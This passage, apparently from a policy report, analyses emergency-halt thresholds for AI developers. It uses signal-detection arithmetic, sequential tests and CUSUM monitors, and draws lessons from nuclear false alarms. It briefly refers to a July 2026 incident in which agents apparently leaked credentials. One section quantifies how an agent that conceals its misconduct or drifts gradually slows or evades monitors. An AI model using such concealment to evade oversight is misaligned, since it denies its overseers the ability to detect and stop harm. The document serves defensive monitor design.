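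For AI, nobody knows those probabilities or costs. The rule's threshold depends roughly on the product of the base rate and the cost ratio, so overestimating either one tenfold lowers the threshold by the same amount. In the example, the best policy would cause about 0.6 false halts a year if the base rate were really 1 in 10,000, and about 12 if it were 1 in 100. Two careful teams could easily disagree that much about the base rate. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to settings where safety is critical and uncertainty is high, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify.

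A defender of the low threshold can answer that a company can't avoid guessing how much worse a missed danger is than a false halt, because any threshold for halting implies a ratio between the two. If a company halts only when it thinks danger is at least 10 per cent likely, it is behaving as though a missed danger were nine times as bad as a false halt. It seems better to write that ratio down, so that people can argue about it.

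The defender can also point out that uncertainty about the stakes lowers the best threshold. Someone who thinks the cost ratio is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000 should act on the average, about 5,000, which comes almost entirely from the higher guess. This is right, but it also means that whoever imagines the worst catastrophe can end up setting the threshold. Even a 1 per cent chance that the ratio is one million adds 10,000 to the average.

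At a ratio of one million (the bottom row of the table), a monitor far better than most medical tests would stop the work in 41 of 52 weeks. The default changes from proceeding to halting at a much lower ratio. At a ratio of 10,000, the rule is to halt when the probability of danger exceeds about 1 in 10,000, but the probability in an ordinary week is already 1 in 1,000 before anyone looks at the monitor. The work may therefore proceed only in weeks when the evidence is clearly reassuring.

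One reply is to accept this. If a system really has a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of causing something that terrible, perhaps nobody should run it without strong positive evidence that it is safe. That is hard to object to given the numbers, but it is an argument about whether to start the system, which people can decide over months with all the evidence available. An emergency halt that is on most of the time is a poor substitute for making that decision properly.

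Another reply is that the ratio of harms is rarely so extreme, because a long halt can also do serious damage. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he entered the field because he expected AI to become the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments for major diseases. If he is right, long delays mean more deaths from those diseases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that argument, but it could still be true.

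The downsides of a halt depend heavily on how long it lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on rules for pacing AI companies, estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a halted leader. On that estimate, a leader that stops for an afternoon loses almost none of its lead. The case for a very low threshold is therefore much stronger when a halt lasts hours than when it may last months.

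The formula also treats each week as a separate decision, but false halts affect later ones. Swets and colleagues describe cockpit alarms that go off so often that people worry pilots will ignore a real emergency or respond to it slowly. A defender can count this damage as part of the harm from a false halt. If lost trust doubles that harm, a ratio of 10,000 becomes 5,000, and the best policy causes about nine false halts a year instead of 12. But the tenth false halt in a year probably does more damage than the first, so no single figure will be right for all of them.

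Treating the weeks as separate can also make a low threshold look worse than it is, because false alarms often share a cause. If the same harmless maintenance job sets off the monitor every Monday, engineers can fix the problem after the first or second halt and prevent the other false halts in the forecast. The monitor also has more than one chance to catch a danger that lasts several weeks.

On balance, the stakes justify halting on evidence that will usually prove misleading, as long as each halt is short and causes little disruption. It would still be unjustified to set the threshold by assuming the largest imaginable ratio of harm from a missed emergency to harm from a false alarm, then accept however many halts result.

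### How AI developers set their thresholds

Other dangerous industries often start with a numerical limit on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation guidance that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. They promise to take certain precautions if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "if-then commitment". In December 2025, METR compared twelve developers' policies and found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

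A model's capabilities are only an indirect measure of its risk. Whether a model that can help make a weapon leads to any deaths also depends on who can use it and what defences exist. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that developers who consider only whether harm is possible, not how likely it is, can set thresholds that are too strict. But they think risk estimates are too unreliable to decide by alone, so they recommend that companies define how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. That seems a reasonable compromise, and it would make companies state some of the guesses that the formula needs.

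Because each company chooses its own thresholds, similar evidence can lead to different responses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a hacking test in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model's cyber capability as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same test in six of ten attempts, but this triggered no response under Anthropic's scaling policy, which has no threshold for cyber capability.

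A capability threshold also leaves open how sure the developer must be that a model has crossed it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, which for cybersecurity means roughly that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In signal detection terms, OpenAI set a low threshold of evidence when it acted on its Astra model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, after preliminary tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, so it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

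OpenAI's 30-minute rule is similar, because staff must pause unless they can "conclusively" rule out an alert. OpenAI doesn't give a number, but if "conclusively" means 99 per cent sure, the company is treating a missed danger as about 99 times as bad as a false halt. That ratio is modest compared with what the catastrophic argument implies, and it seems plausible for pausing a test run.

Anthropic has had trouble with the same question. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A report is less disruptive than a halt, so it makes sense to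 require one on much less evidence.

Under the current version of Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. Acting on a forecast gives a company more time to prepare, but it will sometimes prepare for things that don't happen. In this case the planned response consists of measures such as closer monitoring, alignment tests and published risk reports, and the policy doesn't require a halt.

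An earlier version of Anthropic's policy might have required a halt. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in developers' safety policies, records one such pause commitment being replaced by a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Anthropic announced that it was dropping the unilateral pause commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit.

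Anthropic used that freedom on 30 November 2026, when it put off releasing its latest model for six weeks. Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This was a considered delay rather than an emergency halt, but the trigger was again a judgement, and outsiders cannot tell what evidence would have led to a different decision. Developers that do promise to pause can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's pause policy a score of only 25 per cent and suggested linking it to clear thresholds so that the decision would be unambiguous.

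*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for outside assessors to enforce a numerical ceiling on risk. The group's example is a 1 per cent existential risk per company per month. A company that stayed exactly at that ceiling would run a risk of about 11 per cent over a year, more than 1,000 times the nuclear industry's limit, for a far worse harm. The ceiling also implies that an existential catastrophe is only about 100 times as bad as losing a month of one company's work. Almost nobody believes that, so the figure makes more sense as a guess at what companies might accept, or at what assessors could measure, than as the best threshold.

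## Counting the false halts that a shorter wait adds

The weekly example assumed a monitor with a d′ of 3 and ignored the time needed to collect the evidence. A few simple assumptions are enough to show how many false halts a shorter wait adds.

### A fixed wait

Suppose one hour of evidence gives a d′ of 1, and each hour's evidence is independent of the last. The company adds up the hourly scores. After n hours, the gap between the average totals for dangerous and safe systems is n times as large. The random scatter is only √n times as large, because high and low hours partly cancel out. Dividing the gap by the scatter gives

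d′ after n hours = √n × d′ after one hour

The company checks once a week and wants to keep catching 93 per cent of dangers. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* gives the standard formula, d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate), where Z converts a proportion into standard deviations. The hit rate and d′ together determine the false-alarm rate, and multiplying that rate by 52 gives about how many false halts to expect each year.

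| Hours of evidence | d′ | False-alarm rate | False halts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.7 | 79% | 41 |
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 36 |
| 4 | 2 | 31% | 16 |
| 9 | 3 | 7% | 3.5 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.6% | 0.3 |

With no evidence, the company could catch 93 per cent of dangers by halting at random in 93 per cent of weeks, or about 48 times a year. An hour of evidence reduces that by only 12 halts a year. Waiting 16 hours instead of nine removes only three halts a year, but that is more than 90 per cent of the halts that remain at nine hours.

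The company could instead keep false halts at 3.5 a year and let the hit rate fall. It would then catch 69 per cent of dangers with four hours of evidence and 31 per cent with one.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A fixed wait wastes time on easy cases. If the logs clearly justify a halt after an hour, there is no reason to read them for another eight. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that avoids this by ending as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way.

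The test takes the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the threshold rule, so that independent pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying. The evidence is measured in nats, and one nat of evidence for danger multiplies the odds of danger by e, or about 2.7. In the example, a dangerous system produces an average of 0.5 nats of evidence for danger an hour, and a safe one produces an average of minus 0.5.

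Wald's test keeps a running total of the evidence. The company halts if the total reaches an upper limit, dismisses the alert if it reaches a lower one, and otherwise keeps collecting evidence. With limits of plus and minus 2.6 nats, or odds of about 14 to 1 either way, the test has the same error rates as the nine-hour check but takes only about 4.6 hours on average.

*Beyond boundaries*, a review by Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), notes that Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, provided the observations are independent and follow the same distribution. The saving is only an average, though, and about one test in ten in this example would run past nine hours because the evidence stays mixed. If the company has a hard deadline, it still needs a rule for those cases.

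### Watching for a danger that can start at any time

Wald's test suits an alert that somebody has already raised. It is less suitable for watching a system that may be safe for months and then become dangerous, because the company doesn't know when to start adding. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for this in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM procedure, originally for quality control in factories. It has three steps:

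1. After each observation, add its log-likelihood ratio to the running total.
2. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
3. If the total reaches a set limit, raise the alarm.

Here is an invented run with a limit of 3 nats, in which the danger starts at hour 4.

| Hour | Evidence (nats) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −1.1 | 0 (reset) |
| 4 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
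| 5 | +0.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 | +1.6 | 2.7 |
| 7 | +0.8 | 3.5 (alarm) |

The reset matters because the total keeps falling while the system is safe. Without the reset, the total would be about minus 84 nats after one quiet week, and if the system then became dangerous, the total would take another week just to return to zero.

The company could also run nine-hour checks back to back, but each check could raise a false alarm, and there would be about 65 false alarms a year. The checks would take about nine hours on average to catch a danger. A CUSUM monitor with the same number of false alarms would take just under seven hours.

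### The delay formula

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how much delay a given false-alarm rate requires. When false alarms are rare,

average delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / information gained per unit of time

The time between false alarms is measured in observations, here one per hour. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain, you can think of CUSUM as a series of Wald-style tests, with a new one starting at every observation and each having only an upper limit. The alarm goes off when any test reaches its limit. If each test has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching the limit while the system is safe, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 observations. A limit of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, achieves this. Once the danger is real, the total climbs at the information rate, so at 0.5 nats an hour it takes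 about 14 hours to reach 6.9.

Lorden also proved that when false alarms are rare, no other method can have an appreciably shorter worst-case delay. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that Page's rule is exactly optimal by that standard. The third column uses exact formulas for evidence that arrives continuously, from Zhang, Rodosthenous and Hadjiliadis (2014), *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem*.

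| One false alarm every | Delay at 0.5 nats an hour | The same, exact formula | Delay at 1 nat an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 10 hours | 7 hours | 5 hours |
| Year | 18 hours | 15 hours | 9 hours |
| Ten years | 23 hours | 19 hours | 11 hours |

The approximation overestimates each delay by about three hours, but the differences between the rows are accurate. Waiting another eight hours cuts false alarms from 52 a year to one, and each further tenfold cut takes less than five more hours. Doubling the information rate halves every delay.

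These delays cover only detection and checking. Deciding on the halt and carrying it out take additional time. The delays are also averages. With one false alarm a year, roughly one danger in ten would take more than a day to set off the alarm, so a designer with an 18-hour window should aim for an average delay of less than 18 hours.

A company also has to decide whether to count false alarms per monitor or across the whole company. Suppose it watches 1,000 agents separately, about as many as took part in the July 2026 incident, and each monitor gives one false alarm a year. If the false alarms are independent, the company gets nearly three a day. To limit the whole company to one a year, each monitor would have to average one every 1,000 years, which raises the delay from 18 hours to 32.

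Some AI monitors limit false alarms per run instead. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a sequential test that caps the chance of ever flagging a successful run, however long the run lasts. With 1,000 successful runs a day, a 1 per cent cap would allow an average of ten false alarms daily.

### Hours or minutes

Bartroff and Tartakovsky warn that wanting to detect a change quickly often leads to being "trigger-happy". How much that matters depends on the time available. When there are several days to act, halting on the first hour's evidence would be foolish, because waiting a few more hours would remove most of the false alarms. In July, there were 77 hours available to protect Hugging Face's data. A monitor that gathered 0.5 nats of evidence an hour, set to give one false alarm in ten years, would have taken 23 hours on average to raise the alarm, leaving more than two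 days to decide and act.

The window for protecting OpenAI's own secrets on 19 July was two hours and 40 minutes. If the same monitor were set to react that quickly on average, it would give a false alarm about every 12 hours, and there would still be no time left to carry out the halt. If it were set to react within half an hour, it would give a false alarm about every 51 minutes. A monitor with that many false alarms is barely useful, and adjusting its limit won't help.

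Better signals would allow a shorter wait without adding false halts. To react in half an hour with only one false alarm a year, the monitor would need about 22 nats of information an hour, 45 times as much as the ordinary evidence provides. Some evidence is much stronger than that. If a line like the July agent's remark about its leaked token is 10,000 times as likely from a dangerous run as from a safe one, it provides 9.2 nats at once, as much as 18 hours of the ordinary evidence. So when there is little time to react, money is better spent on access to strong evidence, such as an agent's reasoning or a record of the passwords it uses, than on more people to watch the existing score.

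### What monitors of AI systems have achieved

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that companies should monitor deployed models for changes in behaviour much as factories monitor production, and that an alarm could lead to human review or the suspension of a feature. The experiments so far mostly concern ordinary errors rather than dangerous conduct, but they test whether the arithmetic holds for real models.

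Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, ran CUSUM alarms, which accumulate evidence across steps, on agents that had gone wrong, for example by repeating themselves or drifting from their goal. Compared with a simpler monitor that judged each step on its own, the CUSUM alarms raised the detection rate by nine percentage points when at most three steps remained after the failure, and by 40 points when nine or more remained.

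In another group's collection of agent runs, 61 per cent of failures ended within three steps of starting. Neither monitor caught any failures that short at the 5 per cent false-alarm setting. The short window is again the problem, and waiting longer cannot solve it.

In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured how soon a detector raises an alarm after a language model starts making things up. The detector used 33 measurements for every token. Itkin estimated that these carried 3.5 nats of information per token, enough in theory to raise the alarm after 1.3 tokens with one false alarm per 100. The best detector took 11.5 tokens and caught only about a quarter of the cases. Much of the gap arose because the detector's score captured only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats.

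Itkin then tried to close the gap. Recalibrating the score did not change its information rate. Adding a new measurement put another 0.83 nats into the data, but the detector was no faster because the trained score did not pick them up. More logging therefore does not necessarily make a monitor faster. The formula must use the information rate that the monitor actually extracts, which a company can find out only by testing the monitor.

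### When the assumptions fail

The calculations assume that each hour brings independent evidence. Xie points out that a model's interactions depend on one another, because earlier answers and users' reactions shape later ones. A harmless cause, such as an odd maintenance job, can also make a safe system look suspicious for the whole of a check. If such lasting causes account for half the random variance in the hourly score, nine hours of evidence gives a d′ of only 1.3, and the company has 29 false halts a year instead of 3.5. No wait would bring the number below about 28. Asking the engineer whether a maintenance job is running would help more than collecting another day of the same logs.

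*SafetyDrift* (2026) reports a similar result. A language model judging agents' actions one at a time caught 53 per cent of violations and wrongly flagged 38 per cent of safe runs. Showing it three steps of context raised the hit rate to 58 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 47 per cent. In effect, the extra context mostly lowered the judge's threshold for flagging a run. A different monitor, based on a statistical model of how runs develop, caught over 90 per cent of violations with a false-alarm rate below 15 per cent.

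Converting observations into hours at a fixed rate is also risky. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) points out that the time between an agent's actions varies by orders of magnitude across deployments. An agent that acts every second supplies evidence faster than one that acts every hour, but it can also do damage faster. A designer may do better to express both the window and the delay as numbers of actions, and then check how quickly the agent can take them.

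Page's procedure also requires the designer to know what pattern the evidence would follow if there were danger, because the likelihood ratio compares the evidence with that specific pattern. Detection is fast if the chosen measure matches the change that occurs, but a poor match may leave little or no power to detect it, according to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026).

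Two methods offer partial remedies. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a test that averages over many possible rates of unsafe events, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right one. The test's limit on false alarms doesn't require independent observations, but it does require a reliable upper bound on how often unsafe events happen in normal operation. Dubey's monitors learn only from healthy runs, so they need no examples of failure, but they must be calibrated to what is healthy for each model. A monitor that Dubey calibrated on one model and moved to another without recalibration gave false alarms on 75 per cent of healthy runs. A company that replaces its model and keeps the old alarm settings could make the same mistake.

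The hardest case is a system that hides what it is doing. The information rate depends on the square of the signal, so an agent that halves the visible signs of its misconduct cuts the rate to a quarter. The CUSUM monitor with one false alarm a year, which needed about 15 hours on the exact formula, would need about 70 hours against this agent, or 48 if the designer had tuned it for the weaker signal. If the agent left only a quarter of the usual signs, the original monitor would need about 20 days.

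An agent can also change slowly. In simulations, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found that a monitor with a fixed baseline for normal behaviour raised alarms when agents were merely learning. A monitor that kept updating its baseline avoided this problem but could miss an agent that turned bad gradually enough. They suspect that every monitor faces this trade-off. If they are right, a designer who expects deliberate concealment should not rely on the delay formula to decide how long to wait.

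## What nuclear launch on warning shows about deciding in minutes

The United States and Russia can each detect incoming nuclear missiles and fire their own before the first one lands, a posture called launch on warning. For decades, both have been ready to make this decision, which is far graver than an AI halt, in less time than OpenAI gives its staff to check an alert. The early false alarms are well documented, and people have long argued about how much evidence a leader should have before firing. Some of this applies to AI, but a launch and a halt differ in ways that change how cautious a designer should be.

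### Why fixed missiles create pressure to fire

The pressure to decide in minutes comes mostly from intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which the United States keeps in underground silos. An enemy knows where the silos are and can aim at them. If the president waits for an attack to land, it may destroy the ICBMs before anyone can fire them. War on the Rocks dates the American launch-on-warning posture to 1979, when planners feared that the country could not retaliate after such an attack.

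An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the US would use that time. Satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground radars could pick up the missiles about ten minutes after launch. Officers would assess the data and call in more senior people until they reached the president, who would have less than ten minutes to decide. The Pentagon's command centre could send out the order in a minute. ICBMs could leave their silos two minutes after the crews received it, and nobody could recall them after launch.

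Detection and execution are already about as fast as they can be, so any delay cuts into the time for checking and deciding. Missiles from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time. Early on 3 October 1979, a warning system reported such a missile off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide, later said he had wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had actually picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

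A president may also worry about being killed before giving an order. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) points out that getting a usable order from a successor would then be very difficult.

### How a warning reaches the president

After a series of false alarms, the US Senate's Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of conference call. In the first, a missile display conference, duty officers look at unusual data. If the commander of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks, thinks a threat is possible, the second level, a threat assessment conference, brings in more senior people and starts measures to protect US forces. The third, a missile attack conference, brings in the president.

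| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers evaluated 147 possible threats in 18 months, or about two a week, and none was an attack. Only four warnings led to a threat assessment conference. One of the four concerned real missiles. A Soviet submarine crew had fired them in training, and one seemed to be on an unusual course.

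Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites have to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, but other heat sources can look like one. The military can tolerate so many false alarms because the first response to a warning is a phone call between people already on duty. An AI company could likewise set a low alert threshold on its monitors if the first response to an alert is a quick check by an engineer.

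Going through every level also takes time, so officers can skip some. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that calls normally escalate from the bottom up. But in a massive surprise attack, the officers in charge would probably bring in the president immediately.

### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

A satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine, while a radar detects an object in flight. The US military normally wants both to detect an attack before it treats a warning as reliable, a rule it calls dual phenomenology. The rule works because something that causes a false alarm in one sensor usually doesn't cause one in the other. A burning gas well may look like a rocket engine to a satellite, but it won't show up on radar as a missile.

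Suppose that each type of sensor gives a false warning on 1 per cent of nights and catches 95 per cent of real attacks. If their errors are independent, both will give a false warning on only 0.01 per cent of nights, and both will detect about 90 per cent of real attacks. Requiring the two to agree therefore cuts false alarms a hundredfold, but it nearly doubles the share of missed attacks and makes the military wait for the radar.

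The gain disappears if both signals pass through something that can corrupt them together, such as a shared computer. A vote among AI monitors that all read the same logs would have the same problem.

The rule may also weaken in a crisis, when it matters most. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, cite Bruce Blair, a former ICBM launch officer who became a leading critic of the posture. According to Blair, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about an enemy's intentions, and any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. NORAD was also prepared to count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it.

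Treating political tension as equal to a radar sighting probably gives it far too much weight. A crisis makes an attack more likely, so less evidence should be needed, but most crises end without a nuclear attack, while radars rarely show a missile raid that isn't there. An AI company could make a similar mistake after a frightening incident if it treated general worry about a model as confirmation of the next alert.

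### Four false alarms

| Date | What the warning showed | Cause | Duration | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass missile attack on the United States | Data simulating an attack got into NORAD's live system | About 6 minutes | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
| 3 June 1980 | Submarine missiles, then ICBMs, heading for the United States | A failed computer chip | About 30 minutes | The sensors showed nothing and the numbers made no sense |
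| 26 September 1983 | Five US ICBMs heading for the Soviet Union | Sunlight reflecting off high clouds | Minutes | The duty officer judged it false, and radars showed no missiles |
| 25 January 1995 | A possible US submarine missile near Russia | A Norwegian research rocket | Minutes | Radar showed it was not heading for Russia |

In the 1979 case, NORAD launched ten fighter aircraft, and the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) explains that software for testing NORAD's computers had got into the regular warning display, correcting press reports that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD never reproduced the fault, despite trying. It had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but had been refused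 the money.

Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, tells a more alarming story in his memoirs. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom told him that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive links these calls to the November alarm, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places them in June 1980. NORAD officers later said they had thought the November warning was very probably false almost from the start, so if the calls came then, their doubts were slow to reach the White House.

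Officers had some reasons to doubt the warning that night. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, and that staff at radar sites told the warning centre they saw no attack.

The June 1980 alarm came from a simple design flaw. NORAD constantly checked its lines to the other command posts by sending test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the messages going out, so when Strategic Air Command called about the missiles on its screens, they said they had no sign of any.

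Strategic Air Command had already ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. All the command posts soon concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the apparent attack followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. A duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But these conferences automatically put forces on alert, and a command plane in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

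The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter, reports that engineers first changed the software to recognise a repeat of the error. When the fault recurred on 6 June, the new software did not immediately identify it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD later gave its test messages a different format from real warnings, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that in most cases they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before alerting the bombers.

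In 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet duty officer when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellites, so he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Unlike the officers in 1979, he was working at a time of high tension, as Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. His judgement was right, but the same reasoning would have failed if the United States had planned a small first strike.

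The rocket in the 1995 incident carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the Russian radar crews, and the rocket looked to them like a missile from a US submarine. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. Barrett and colleagues know of no other case in which early warning of an attack led a US or Russian leader to explicitly consider an immediate nuclear response.

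### What the risk models calculate

All these alarms ended without a launch, so they can't directly show how likely a launch is. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used a mathematical model and NORAD's data to estimate the chance of a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack. They put it at about 50 per cent in a long crisis with both superpowers ready to launch on warning. They did not estimate how often such a crisis would happen.

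Barrett and colleagues tried to fill that gap. They assume that there is most likely one US-Russian crisis every 50 years, lasting 13 to 30 days, and take their false-alarm rates from US data for 1977 to 1983. They then estimate how many alarms would still be unresolved when time ran out, using the formula

share still unresolved = e^(−time available / average time to resolve an alarm)

In one model of nuclear false alarms, the average time to resolve an alarm is most likely about 3.5 minutes. If a single type of sensor reports ICBMs heading for the United States, leaders most likely have about 20 minutes to decide, and 0.3 per cent of false alarms would still be unresolved by then. If the sensor reports submarine-launched missiles, leaders have a little over three minutes, and about 40 per cent of false alarms would still be unresolved.

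A crisis brings many such alarms. In the middle year of the data, NORAD evaluated 149 possible threats, or about 12 every 30 days. The chance of at least one unresolved alarm among those 12 would be about 4 per cent if they all looked like ICBMs and over 99 per cent if they all looked like submarine missiles. The sensors would be equally unreliable in both cases, and the difference would come entirely from the time available to evaluate each alarm.

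Barrett and colleagues estimate the average risk of a nuclear war started by a false alarm at about 2 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the average falls to 1 per cent. The fact that no such war has happened doesn't rule out a 2 per cent risk, since a constant risk of that size would leave a 47 per cent chance of 37 years without one.

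These numbers depend heavily on guesses. Nobody knows how likely a leader is to fire on a false alarm in a crisis, so Barrett and colleagues treat every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible. The resulting average of 50 per cent may be much too high. Their false-alarm data are also decades old, and they assume that Russia's system works much like the American one. They advise giving more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

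The effect of extra time is therefore more informative than the overall risk. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. There would be just as many false alarms, but officers could resolve more of them before anyone had to decide.

### The argument over longer decision time

Critics of launch on warning think the time pressure makes a mistaken war more likely. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, argue that US policy pushes a president towards launching. The Japan Times (2017) reports Blair's estimate that a president would have at most ten minutes to decide. Blair also thought that older safeguards, such as confirming that an attack was really in progress, weakened once the option of launching under attack entered war plans in the late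 1970s.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks that officials blame false alarms on a cheap chip or a careless technician instead of admitting that the system is badly designed. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have escalated much further under slightly different conditions, such as a Soviet missile test on the same night or a serious political dispute.

Hart and Goldwater were more reassured. They concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people had recognised the error and prevented any irrevocable action. But they wondered whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of bad data. Sagan's criticism is compatible with their conclusion, since a system that works well in calm conditions can still fail in a crisis.

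Defenders reject the label "hair trigger". The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* (2021) argues that the president can launch before an attack lands but doesn't have to. The option deters attack, because an enemy can't be sure of destroying the ICBMs on the ground. If the data are unclear, the president can wait for the attack to land and retaliate with surviving forces. Waiting is possible mainly because an enemy can't easily find submarines at sea.

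This is a good answer to the charge that a president must use the ICBMs or lose the ability to respond. It also makes the option less valuable, because a country that can safely wait has less need to fire early. The Heritage Foundation adds that a false alarm is improbable because a real attack would probably follow rising tensions. But sensors can also fail during a crisis, when a false alarm would be most believable. In Barrett and colleagues' main estimate, about half the risk comes from crises, even though crises are rare.

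One proposed reform is to take missiles off alert, so that firing them would take hours or days. NTI, a nuclear-security organisation, favours ending readiness for prompt launch. The main objection is that a crisis could then start a race to put the missiles back on alert. Each side might see the other's preparations as the start of an attack, and whoever finished first might be tempted to strike. Each side would also find it hard to verify that the other's missiles were off alert. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has suggested that each side secretly lower its alert for part of the time, so that an attacker would never know when to strike. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the risk would roughly halve if both sides did this half the time.

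US policy still includes the option to launch before impact. Knight-Boyle reports that only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a rule the Pentagon reaffirmed in 2024, and that no law requires the president to consult anyone. During the Cold War, some commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, but presidents gradually withdrew it, apparently ending with a NORAD authority in 1992. According to Kehler, they did so because the risks had come to outweigh the benefits.

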